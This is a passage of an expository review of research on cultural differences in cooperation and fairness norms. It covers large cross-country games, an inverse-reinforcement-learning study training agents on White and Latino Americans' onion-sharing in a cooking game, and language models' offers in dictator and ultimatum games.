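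The researchers matched each participant with a stranger from the same country and let her choose $100 or $70 for herself. If both players chose $70, the researchers would donate $400 to a charity that fights global warming. Her choice therefore did not affect the other player's earnings. A participant who chose $70 gave up $30 in the hope that the stranger would do the same and the climate would benefit.

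Whether that is worth doing depends on what she expects the stranger to do. Suppose she values each dollar of the donation at v dollars of her own and thinks the stranger will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worthwhile if 400 × v × p is more than 30. If she is certain the stranger will take the $100, she should take it too, however much she cares about the climate. The game therefore measures conditional cooperation, a willingness to contribute if others do, and gives no information about how she would split $10.

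*Most people cooperate* (University of Bonn, 2026) reports that 69% of participants worldwide cooperated, but on average they expected only 47% of others to do so. Under the formula above, someone who expects 47% of others to cooperate will cooperate herself if she values a donated dollar at 16 cents or more. If she knew the true figure was 69%, she would cooperate at 11 cents or more. So a person who values it at 13 cents keeps her $100 only because she underestimates how many others cooperate. People underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86.0% cooperated, while participants expected 47.6% to do so.

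The phrase "descriptive norm" can mean what people usually do or what they believe others usually do, and these figures show a gap between the two. People usually cooperated, but they believed the split between cooperating and defecting was closer to even. An agent trained on people's choices would learn how they usually act, while one trained on what people say about each other would learn what they believe others do. The researchers narrowed the gap by telling a randomly chosen group of participants that most of the world's population regards climate change as a serious problem, which raised both their expectations of others and their own cooperation.

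In the working paper, national cooperation rates range from 28% in Egypt to 91% or 92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. Since the donation requires both people in a pair to cooperate, random pairs would trigger it about 8% of the time in Egypt and 84% in the most cooperative countries. Andre and colleagues found significant differences in cooperation rates in 63% of all country pairs. Countries with more similar answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running poll about beliefs and values, also had more similar cooperation rates.

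Egyptian spectators were among the most willing in the world to share out a lottery winner's money, yet Egyptians cooperated least in the climate game. These results are compatible, because an Egyptian participant might believe in sharing but doubt that a foreign charity will do any good, or that a stranger will give up $30 for it. A ranking of countries by how "prosocial" they are would put Egypt near the top or at the bottom, depending on the game.

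In 114 countries, participants knew that the researchers would draw one country at random and then pay one in ten of its participants, so each person's decision had only about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting. In the other 11 countries, the decision was purely hypothetical. Still, countries whose participants cooperated more in the game also had higher rates of blood donation and COVID-19 vaccination, so the answers seem to be related to behaviour outside the survey.

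### A meta-analysis that found no differences

By contrast, a 2022 meta-analysis by Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues found no significant differences in cooperation between societies and no systematic link between cooperation and cultural factors. It pooled more than 1,500 studies of cooperation going back to 1958.

Andre and colleagues attribute the disagreement to method. The older studies differed in group size, payment, the number of options, and whether players could communicate or punish each other. Spadaro's team had to adjust statistically for these differences before comparing countries, which is hard when laboratories in different countries favour different designs. If most Dutch experiments let players talk and most Japanese ones do not, an analyst cannot easily tell how much of the gap between the two countries is due to talking. About 80% of the studies also came from Western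 samples, which leaves fewer data for the comparisons where a large difference is most likely.

Another possible reason is that 85% of the studies used students, who may resemble each other across countries more than the general public does. Andre and colleagues recalculated each country's cooperation rate using only younger people with at least a secondary education, which allows a partial test of this explanation. The new rates were still uncorrelated with Spadaro's estimates across 65 countries, so the use of students probably isn't the main explanation.

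The climate game may also exaggerate the differences. Countries vary in how worried people are about global warming and how much they trust charities, and either could change the cooperation rate without any difference in how people treat each other. The best check is a study that used one design everywhere and let players benefit each other directly. In 2021, Angelo Romano and colleagues had about 18,000 people in 42 countries play a prisoner's dilemma online and found systematic differences between countries. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues had found the same in 2008 among students in 15 countries. These results make it more likely that the differences are real and that the meta-analysis was too noisy to detect them. But Romano's national averages account for only about 9% of the variation in Andre and colleagues' cooperation rates, so how cooperative a country is in one game is a weak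 guide to how cooperative it is in the other.

Romano's team also varied who the other player was. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by a similar amount across the 42 countries. Views on whether people should favour their own group vary more. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022), in *Moral Universalism*, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries and found large differences, both within and between countries, in how people think one should treat others in different kinds of relationships. A norm fitted to games between compatriots may therefore be wrong for two people from different countries, even if it describes both countries well.

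### Students, future executives and everyone else

National samples also show that students, the standard participants, are unusual. Inequality aversion is much rarer among students than in the broad samples that Fehr and Charness cite, so a formula fitted to students would give equality too little weight for many of the people it was later applied to.

Student samples may be more reliable for ranking countries by cooperation than for estimating each country's cooperation rate. When Andre and colleagues restricted their data to younger, educated people, the links between national cooperation rates and outcomes such as vaccination hardly changed. A researcher could therefore probably use students to learn whether Germans cooperate more than Egyptians, but would need a cross-section of Germans to estimate how many of them cooperate.

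Other educated groups differ from the public in their own ways. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) asked MBA students in the United States to redistribute earnings between two workers. The table compares the average Gini coefficients after the students' redistribution with those from representative American samples.

| Source of the inequality | MBA students | Representative American samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
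| Luck | 0.43 | About 0.36 |
| Merit | 0.62 | About 0.56 |

The gap of 0.07 in the luck treatment is equivalent to seven in every 100 spectators letting the winner keep everything instead of splitting the money equally. MBA students also responded far more strongly when redistribution was costly. To train the budget assistant, companies are likely to ask managers how a budget should be divided, and managers who think like these students would give it examples of more unequal divisions than the rest of the staff would. They would also teach it to give more weight to the total. Statisticians can reweight a sample so that each group counts in proportion to its size, but only if the sample includes enough people from every group.

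### How much of the variation is between countries?

Falk and his colleagues had earlier used the Gallup World Poll to run the Global Preferences Survey, which measured altruism, reciprocity and several other traits among 80,000 people in 76 countries. Only about a tenth of the variation in altruism and reciprocity was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Some of the variation within countries is noise from people who misheard a question or answered carelessly. But the between-country share is close to the 12% that Henrich and colleagues found for offers in small-scale societies.

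Country matters even less for the decision to cooperate. Based on Andre and colleagues' figures, national cooperation rates have a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, or a variance of 0.01. When 69% of people choose one of two options, the variance of individual choices is 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. Differences between countries therefore account for roughly 5% of the total variance.

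Even with a share this small, some countries can differ widely, as Egypt and Sweden do. But a national average is a poor guide to any two people. Canada has the largest share of meritocrats of the 60 countries, yet if the assistant serves two Canadians picked at random, the chance that both are meritocrats is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. How often this causes trouble depends on the case. A meritocrat and a libertarian will agree that a colleague can have more of the budget if she has plainly done better work, but they will disagree if she merely asked on a lucky day.

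## A learning agent trained on two cultural groups

The studies described so far fit formulas to people's choices to describe those people. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, also had a software agent act on the fitted formula. They trained one agent on the behaviour of White Americans and another on that of Latino Americans, then compared how much each agent valued sharing. An earlier version, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), calls a universal moral code for AI "difficult or even impossible" to construct. The team instead proposes that AI systems learn local values by watching people, as children do.

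### The onion game

Participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooking under time pressure. Two chefs work in neighbouring kitchens, and each has 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. Each soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can save the other chef the walk by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time she could have spent on her own soup. As in a dictator game, the better-placed player alone decides whether to give.

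Each participant played on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. Participants did not know that the other chef was always a bot. In rounds 1 and 3, the bot called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, it gave onions to a randomly chosen half of the participants and none to the rest.

The players were 300 adults living in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. The team expected Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latino Americans as more concerned with group harmony and White Americans as more concerned with personal achievement. In round 1, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants.

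This gap is unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001), but it is small compared with the differences within each group. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, larger than the averages. The published test statistic implies that group membership accounted for about 4% of the variance in sharing, close to the proportion that countries account for in the climate game. In round 3, a few minutes later, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

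The two groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women in round 1. The paper's appendix reports that the gender effect was "about 10%", double the group effect, but doesn't give it in onions per soup. If men passed 0.10 more onions per soup than women, the extra men in the Latino group would alone produce a gap of 0.26 × 0.10, or 0.026 onions, about a quarter of the observed gap. If men passed 0.20 more, the extra men would produce about half of it.

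Oliveira and colleagues found that the group difference remained significant after they controlled for gender, age and politics, so gender cannot fully explain it. But the statistical controls did not change the agents' training data, and the team does not describe reweighting it. Some of the generosity of the agent trained on Latino participants therefore probably comes from the larger number of men in that group.

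Participants also lost no money by sharing. They received $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so passing an onion only reduced their points. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez used the same kind of cooking game in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, but paid players 20 cents for every dish their team delivered. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a payout tied to performance may have exaggerated the difference between their groups.

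### From onion trips to a reward function

The team trained its agents only on data from round 1. It split each participant's play into short traces, each starting when the participant picks up an onion and ending when she puts it on the bridge or in her own pot. This gave 2,958 traces, about ten per person, of which 476 ended at the bridge. The team made four training sets from the full collection: the Latino traces, the White traces, all the sharing traces and all the cooking traces. The last two sets produced reference agents, one fully altruistic and the other not altruistic at all.

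These traces contain more sharing than the reported averages suggest. The 2,482 onions that participants put in their own pots were enough for at most 827 soups, so participants shared at least 0.58 onions per soup. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The averages may leave out players who shared onions but delivered no soup, or count them as zero. If so, those players had more influence on the agents' training data than on the averages.

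To turn traces into a reward function, Oliveira and colleagues used a method called maximum-entropy IRL. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to model how taxi drivers choose routes. It applies the softmax rule to whole sequences of actions:

P(path) = e^(reward of path) / (sum of e^(reward) over all possible paths)

Many probability distributions over routes could match the roads that drivers used on average. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, so it assumes no preferences beyond those needed to match the data. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to GPS records from 25 cab drivers in Pittsburgh to learn how undesirable the drivers found each kind of road and turn. On trips the model had not seen, its most likely route matched an average of 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model based only on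 travel time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a closely related method, maximum causal entropy IRL, as the most popular formulation of IRL.

In the taxi study, the reward was a weighted sum of road features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network, which allows the value of one feature to depend on the others. Oliveira and colleagues used this version. Their program repeats the following steps:

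1. It describes each moment of the game with 18 numbers, called features. Fourteen of them give the chef's position and the direction she faces. The other four record whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the chef is holding an onion and whether the other chef is holding one.
2. A small neural network converts the 18 numbers into a single reward. At first its weights are just starting values, so the rewards mean nothing.
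3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent, by trial and error, to collect as much of this reward as it can. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy.
4. The program works out how often this policy would bring the agent to each state of the game, and subtracts that from how often the human players were there.
5. It adjusts the network so that the reward rises in states that people visited more often than the agent did, and falls in states that they visited less often. It then goes back to step 2 with the new network.

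To see how the rewards settle, suppose a chef holding an onion can make only two trips, to the bridge or to the pot, and people go to the bridge 16% of the time, as in the full set of traces. With both rewards at zero, the softmax rule predicts that half of all trips go to the bridge. The program lowers the reward for the bridge by 0.34, the difference between the predicted and observed shares, and raises the reward for the pot by the same amount. The prediction falls to 34%, then to 26% and 23% after the next two updates, and the changes stop once it reaches 16%. By then, the reward for the pot is about 1.65 higher than the reward for the bridge. Only this difference can be learned from the traces, because adding 10 to both rewards would fit them equally well.

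The other chef's behaviour could have made the inference even harder. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* that IRL becomes less reliable when several agents learn or act at once, because each agent's environment keeps changing. Oliveira and colleagues avoided most of this problem by making the other chef a bot with a fixed program. A system that learned from two people adapting to each other would still face it.

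### What 0.08 and 0.27 mean

Both agents learned to put a high value on onions in their own pot, which is the point of the game, but they differed on the features related to helping. If onions in an agent's own pot are worth 1, the agent trained on White participants valued the other chef having an onion at 0.08, and the agent trained on Latino participants valued it at 0.27.

The values 0.08 and 0.27 are scaled summaries of what the neural network does, because a network has no single weight for each feature. Latino participants' rate of sharing was only 1.7 times the other group's, and the exponential in the softmax rule means that rewards and behaviour need not change in proportion. The values therefore don't show that Latino participants cared more than three times as much about the other chef.

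The other chef holding an onion is a less direct sign of generosity than it sounds, because each human trace ends when the participant puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up. If the other chef is holding an onion during a trace, it must have fetched that onion itself or received it earlier. An onion on the bridge is closer to the act of giving, and the Latino-trained agent valued that more highly too.

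The researchers compared the agents' overall altruism using a "sharing ratio". For each agent, they calculated the average reward per step that its network assigned to trips on which people had shared an onion, and divided it by the average for trips on which people had cooked one. The ratio was highest for the fully altruistic agent, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the non-altruistic agent.

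This is the right order, which suggests that the training worked. But the ratio compares rewards, not numbers of onions. The University of Washington, where most of the team works, announced that the Latino-trained agent "gave away more onions than the other agent". The paper illustrates this with one sharing trip by the Latino-trained agent and one cooking trip by the White-trained agent, but doesn't report how often either agent shared.

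### Moving the reward to new kitchens

Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that a learned reward can transfer between scenarios described by the same features. For example, a reward for having an onion on the bridge still applies when the bridge is in a different place.

Oliveira and colleagues tested this in six new kitchens, without training the agents further. They moved the chef, the onions and the counters to change how much effort sharing took. In three of the layouts, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it, in two it took more, and in one it took about the same number. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both agents' ratios were relatively high where sharing took fewer steps than cooking.

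The two reward functions therefore keep their order when the geometry changes. But no people played in the new kitchens, so nobody knows whether the order would hold for them, or how much less they would share if the bridge were far away. A Latino participant who passes an onion when it takes her two seconds might not when it takes six, and researchers could learn a lot from the size of that change about how she weighs her own score against the other chef's.

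### Keep or donate

The most ambitious test replaced the kitchen with a donation task. At each of 100 time steps, an agent chose between keeping its money and donating one unit to a poorer agent. The donor started with 5 units and the other agent with 2, and each lost 1 unit, or sometimes 2, per step to expenses. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the donor received a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other agent received 2. On average, the donor earned 1.25 units per step and the poorer agent earned 0.25, while each spent 1.2 on expenses, so the donor had little to spare.

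The kitchen features don't exist in this task, so the researchers translated two of them by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They kept the values from the cooking game and added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The table shows the resulting rewards.

| Who has any money | White-trained agent | Latino-trained agent |
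| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Only the donor | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the other agent | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| Neither | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then worked out how each agent should behave. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained agent, even when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the chances of a high expense. The agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

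The ranking of the two agents was close to certain before the test began, because in this task they differ only in how much they gain when the other player has money (0.08 versus 0.27). If both maximise their reward correctly, the agent that gains more will make sure the other player has money at least as much of the time as the agent that gains less.

How much each agent donates depends partly on the penalty for running out, which the researchers chose rather than learned from people. Suppose that donating one unit keeps the other agent from running out for one step, but may later leave the donor with nothing for one step. Running out lowers the donor's total reward by 2, because it loses the reward of 1 and incurs the penalty of 1. The White-trained agent should therefore donate if the chance that donating will make it run out is below 0.08/2, or 4%, and the Latino-trained agent if that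 chance is below 13.5%. Without the penalty, those thresholds would double to 8% and 27%.

The researchers made other choices in the translation too. "I am holding an onion" looks like a more literal match for "I have the resource" than "onions in pot". They could also have carried over the reward for having an onion on the bridge, as a reward for giving. An agent with that reward might donate to someone who already had plenty. Oliveira and colleagues say that hand-picked features can introduce bias, and they call learning general features from many tasks an important direction for future work.

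The reward also cannot represent a dislike of inequality, because it depends only on whether each side has anything. Balances of 40 and 1 score the same as balances of 10 and 10, whereas the Fehr–Schmidt formula would score these outcomes differently for anyone with a positive β. If the budget assistant from the first section used this kind of reward for the two colleagues, it would score a split of $999 and $1 as highly as $500 each. Even the fully altruistic agent, which values the other's money as much as its own, has no reason to give more to someone with one unit left than to someone with twenty, unless it expects the first to run out sooner.

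No human participants did the donation task, so we don't know whether its results reflect either group's values. Oliveira and colleagues propose having Latino and White participants do it. If their donations did not match the predictions, the researchers write, the AI would be "culturally misaligned". They mention the experiment in which Maasai men played the trust game differently once it had a local name, as a warning that one narrow task may not capture a culture's values. For example, someone who passes onions to a struggling teammate in a video game may feel differently about making regular payments to a stranger who can't cover his expenses.

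### Kindness that the agents could not learn

The study's clearest human result concerns reciprocity, and it was not used to train the agent. Participants who received onions from the bot in round 2 shared about twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as in round 1, while those who received none hardly changed. A computer decided at random who got help, so the help probably caused the increase. After one minute of help, sharing rose by a factor at least as large as the one separating the two cultural groups.

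The participants may have been repaying a kindness. They may also have concluded that sharing was the normal way to play, which would make the bot's behaviour a descriptive norm. Or they may have learned how much an extra onion helps the chef on the right. Everyone had played in the harder kitchen by then, but only half had received help there.

The agents learned only from round 1, so their training data included no behaviour after a favour. Adding the traces from round 3 would not have helped, because none of the 18 features records what the other player did earlier. The network has to give the same reward after a favour as after a refusal, so it would learn an average of the two. To learn reciprocity, it would need an input for past kindness, which γ provides in Bruhin and colleagues' formula.

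The features also omit both scores, the remaining time, and the exclamation mark that signaled the bot's call for help, all of which participants could see on the screen. A participant might share only when asked, or only when well ahead, but the network cannot learn either rule without the calls for help and the scores. If Latino and White participants differed mainly in how they responded to requests, the agents would learn this as a general difference in how much each group valued the other chef having onions.

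The researchers also didn't ask participants what they thought of the other chef, and some may have suspected that it was a program. If that suspicion was more common in one group, it would explain some of the gap in sharing. Oliveira and colleagues list the lack of data on beliefs and intentions as a limitation.

### Why not simply imitate?

Training each agent to copy what its group did would be easier, and Oliveira and colleagues accept that it would also produce agents that embody each group's average behaviour. They prefer IRL for two reasons. First, a copying system learns which action people took in a given situation, which is of little use in a situation nobody has met, whereas a reward function can score any situation that has the same features. Second, people can inspect the reward. A developer who sees that the value on "other agent has onion" has dropped to zero knows what has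 gone wrong, and could use the same kind of check to look for a prejudice the system had learned from the group.

Both advantages are real in principle, but the study supports the first less than its results suggest, because the team trained no imitation agent for comparison and collected no human data in the new tasks. In the original kitchen, where human data exist, an imitation agent should do about as well as IRL. IRL should do better in the new kitchens and the donation task, but neither method can be scored there without human data. Recruiting a few hundred people to play in the six new layouts would fill much of this gap.

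The second advantage depends on the features having clear names, which they do here because the researchers designed them. Oliveira and colleagues note that a system that learned its own features might handle more tasks but would be harder to interpret. Clear names can also mislead, as with the feature "other agent has onion".

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) share the objection to imitation, because copied behaviour "cannot be explained in terms of the underlying ethical principles". But they note that most learned rewards have no explicit link to human values either. Their method starts from a list of named values and learns separately what each value means in a particular setting and how much weight each person gives it. In the onion game, it might learn one score for helping,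 another for winning, and how each player balances the two. So far, they have tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. They know the true values in these simulations because they programmed them.

Individual weights would suit the onion data better than group averages do, because so little of the variation lies between the groups. Rajesh Rao, the onion study's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's announcement that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before releasing it there. But an agent tuned to the Latino average would be too generous for many Latino users and not generous enough for others. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) reports that the researchers do not want such systems to categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes. To avoid that,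 an agent would have to start with the group's average and revise it as it observed each person. Oliveira and colleagues don't yet know how much data this kind of adjustment would need. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025), Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, calls the work only an initial "proof of concept".

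## Language models as learners of fairness norms

The agents in the cooking game had to learn about sharing from a few thousand onion trips. Developers train a language model to predict text, so it has processed many descriptions of fairness before anyone shows it a game. A developer who wants such a model to divide money by local norms needs to know whether it can learn a group's norm by observing the group, and which norm it follows when nobody has shown it one.

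### An assistant that rewrites its own instructions

Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Social Contract AI*, tested whether an assistant built on GPT-4 could learn a norm from the ultimatum game. They simulated the group with separate copies of GPT-4, each with a fixed instruction such as "be selfish when making offers". The assistant was another copy, and its instruction, or policy, started out random. Each round of learning had three steps:

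1. The simulated players play eight games with each other and two with the assistant, which proposes in one and responds in the other.
2. A further copy of GPT-4 reads the record of these games and writes a new policy for the assistant, meant to match the players' preferences.
3. The assistant begins the next round with only that policy. It cannot see the earlier games, so whatever it has learned has to be in the written words.

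People can read the result more easily than the onion agents' neural networks. Fränken and colleagues ran 20 simulations per setting, each with five rounds of learning. When all the players had the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after a single revision.

The selfish players always offered nothing and the altruistic ones offered everything, whatever the risk of refusal, so each offer revealed the proposer's policy. Real proposers would be harder to learn from because they might offer half either to be fair or to avoid a refusal, a distinction the assistant never had to make.

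The results were less consistent when the players disagreed. In a group with 80% selfish and 20% altruistic players, about 80% of the 20 runs produced a selfish assistant and the rest an altruistic one. Each assistant adopted only one norm, so a developer who released the assistant from a single run would have about a one in five chance of giving this mostly selfish group an assistant that gives everything away. Averaging the offers would not help either, because the average is 20%, which nobody in the group offers. Fränken and colleagues suggest prompting the assistant to write several policies within one run.

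They also took an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars and asked it to divide grams of medicine. Its offers moved strongly towards altruism. The players had provided no evidence about medicine, so the assistant fell back on its starting assumption, which the researchers had arbitrarily set to altruism. Its offers may still look sensible, since many people would share medicine more readily than money. Something similar happened when the researchers trained it on amounts below 1,000 and tested it on billions. The assistant also learned more slowly when altruistic players made their offers rudely, and after five rounds it was still less generous than they were.

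Much of the work has since moved from simulated players to records of real ones. Researchers fine-tune a model, continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, until it predicts what people did. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) traces this approach to Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B on a collection of psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than specialised cognitive models did. Another system, GeCCo, is more like Social Contract AI. It leaves the language model unchanged and has it write a readable model of people's choices as computer code. These programs did at least as well as Centaur.

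Developers can also fine-tune a model to follow a utility function instead of human choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, one trained on a "rational" utility function and the other on a "moral" one. As proposers in the ultimatum game, both settled on equal splits, so an observer could not tell from the offers alone which function each had learned.

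### What released models do with the money

In *Prompting Fairness*, Henry (2024) had GPT-3.5 divide $100 in the dictator game, and it gave exactly $50 in 56 of 70 rounds. Most of the exceptions came when the prompt described the recipient as a millionaire. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested favoured equal splits. Using Fehr and Schmidt's formula, they estimated a stronger dislike of inequality than human experiments usually show.

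I am wary of comparing those estimates directly. People in those experiments gave up money they could have kept, but a language model has no use for the $50 it gives away. Its answer is closer to an opinion about how to divide money than to a sacrifice. Cook and colleagues also found that they could reliably shift the models' choices, for example by hiding the social context, so the estimates depend on the prompt as well as the model.

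Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models in both games at five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and ran each condition 150 times per model. A proposer who wants money should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game if they understand that the ultimatum responder can reject the offer. Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game.

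| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | More than in the dictator game? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Villagers in Northeast India | 19% | Played only the ultimatum game |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
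| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

The villagers took part in an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues published in 2011, with stakes worth between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of local wages. They are an unusual benchmark because Andersen's team, who wanted to see how responders treat low offers, argued in the instructions that a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should offer the minimum. Polachek and colleagues note that proposers in other experiments offer around 40% on average. Compared with that average, GPT-5.1's offers are close to normal and Claude Opus 4.1's, which match the villagers', are low.

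The models received the same advice in their prompts, so a low offer may only show that a model followed it. The advice may also have affected the comparison between the two games. The argument for a minimal offer is longer in the ultimatum instructions because it has to include why a responder would accept, and the longer argument could have lowered some models' ultimatum offers.

Even so, the models' behaviour differed from the villagers' in ways that the benchmark's low average cannot explain. The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, but among the models only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily. Nine models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, while earlier earnings had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. Seven models, including some already more generous than the villagers, offered more when the prompt also asked them to respond as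 if they were human.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares four models with people who had played the same games on MobLab, an online platform for economics experiments. As dictators, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than the human players did. As responders, GPT, Llama and Qwen would accept lower offers than the human players would. GPT and Qwen therefore seem to combine a high β (dislike of being ahead) with a low α (dislike of being behind), roughly the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people.

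### Whose norm is an equal split?

Polachek and colleagues suspect that the generous models reflect internet text, which often praises fairness. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests another source. In one game with 20 rupees at stake, it includes the words "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally" and an estimate that proposers tend to offer 30% to 40%. This is roughly the standard laboratory result, which comes mostly from WEIRD subjects. A model that bases its offer on published experiments follows the descriptive norm of experimental subjects, even if the prompt states the amount in rupees.

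An equal split could also come from text about what people ought to do, or from later training in which developers reward answers that people like. The offer alone doesn't show which of these produced it. It also doesn't show which country's norms the model learned, because people in many places approve of equal splits between strangers who have done nothing to earn the money. A model's answers would be more informative on questions where populations disagree, such as whether a lottery winner may keep her prize.

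Human dictators may also be the wrong standard for a model that acts for someone else. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) compares ratings of how appropriate each division is when a person makes it and when a language model does. In the dictator game, the ratings peaked at the equal split for both. So a model that always gives half may well behave as people think a dictator should, even though it does not behave like human dictators.

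### Changing the language or the society

If a model has learned different norms from texts in different languages, its offers might change with the language of the game. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models play the ultimatum game against each other, with 100 units to divide. Every ordered pair of different models played 30 games in each language, for a total of 360 games per language. All the prompts were in English, but those for the Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi games included an instruction to bargain only in that language. The prompts for the English games had no such instruction.

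| Language | Average first offer (of 100) | Offers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

The lower offers in Punjabi and the lower acceptance rates in Gujarati and Punjabi are statistically significant. The pattern largely held when Sinha and colleagues reworded the instruction or wrote it in the language's own script. But they collected no choices from people who speak these languages, so the study can't show whether 38 is closer than 43 to what a Punjabi speaker would offer. The models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two small versions of Claude) may just be worse at bargaining in languages that are rarer in their training data. Negotiations were longer in all three Indian languages, which would fit that explanation.

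*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that how much agents cooperate, and how strongly payoff size affects their cooperation, both vary with the language of the prompt. It notes that the prompts' wording also differs between languages, so the differences "cannot be attributed to language alone". Researchers who translate scripts for human players also have difficulty separating the effects of language from those of wording.

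González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, varied the society instead, and had field data from most of the societies they simulated. They searched the web for pages about six peoples, including the Hadza, the Machiguenga, the Tsimane and the Aché, and had a language model turn the pages into a cultural profile. They told GPT-3.5 to answer as a representative member of that society. GPT-3.5 had to say yes or no to each split from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, and they repeated every question 100 times.

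The answers varied between societies, sometimes in the expected direction. For example, the synthetic Machiguenga agreed to give nothing in 20 of 100 dictator games, and the synthetic Aché in only three. But offers and refusal rates were often far from those observed in the field. The most common ultimatum offer was 60% for most of the synthetic societies, compared with 15% among the real Machiguenga. Synthetic responders often refused offers, while the real Aché and Tsimane refused none.

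The model may be reproducing groups' reputations rather than how their members play, as it seems to have done with the Hadza. The synthetic Hadza were generous, although real Hadza players made some of the lowest offers. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles draw mostly on WEIRD writers, with Wikipedia and *National Geographic* among the common sources. Such writers tend to describe how the Hadza share meat, not how they play an anonymous game with a visiting researcher.

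As dictators, the synthetic Yanomami said yes to only four of 1,100 questions. González Bonorino and colleagues describe this as the behaviour closest to pure self-interest, but a selfish dictator would agree every time to give nothing, which alone would produce 100 yeses. It looks more as if the model was refusing to take part in the experiment.

The matches that did occur are also hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5's training text may have included accounts of the original experiments. González Bonorino and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers record a model's predictions for a society nobody has studied and then run the experiment there.

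*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* describes a much larger, country-level comparison, in which eight models answer the Global Preferences Survey across 74 countries and 42 languages. Each synthetic respondent has the same age, location, language and other details as one human respondent. This pairing lets researchers compare the spread of answers within a country as well as the national averages.

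### The right average and the wrong spread

The spread matters because people in a game play with individuals, not averages. Suppose half of the responders in a town accept any offer and the other half refuse anything below 40 out of 100, so their average minimum is 20. In a simulated town where every responder has a minimum of 20, a proposer would learn to offer 20 and keep 80. In the real town, half of the responders would refuse that offer, so she would earn only 40 on average. She would earn 60 if she offered 40.

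*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with human answers from a large personality survey and from games played on MobLab by people from more than 50 countries. Across nine tasks, the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages but had the narrowest spread of the models examined this way. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices, reproduced 93% of the human spread, but its averages were less accurate than Claude Opus 5's.

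The next table shows how far five models' answers were from those of human players in each role. The score is the average distance a model's answers would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 100, for their distribution to match the human one. Resampling the human answers gives an average score of about 2 across all the games, so that is roughly the best a model could do.

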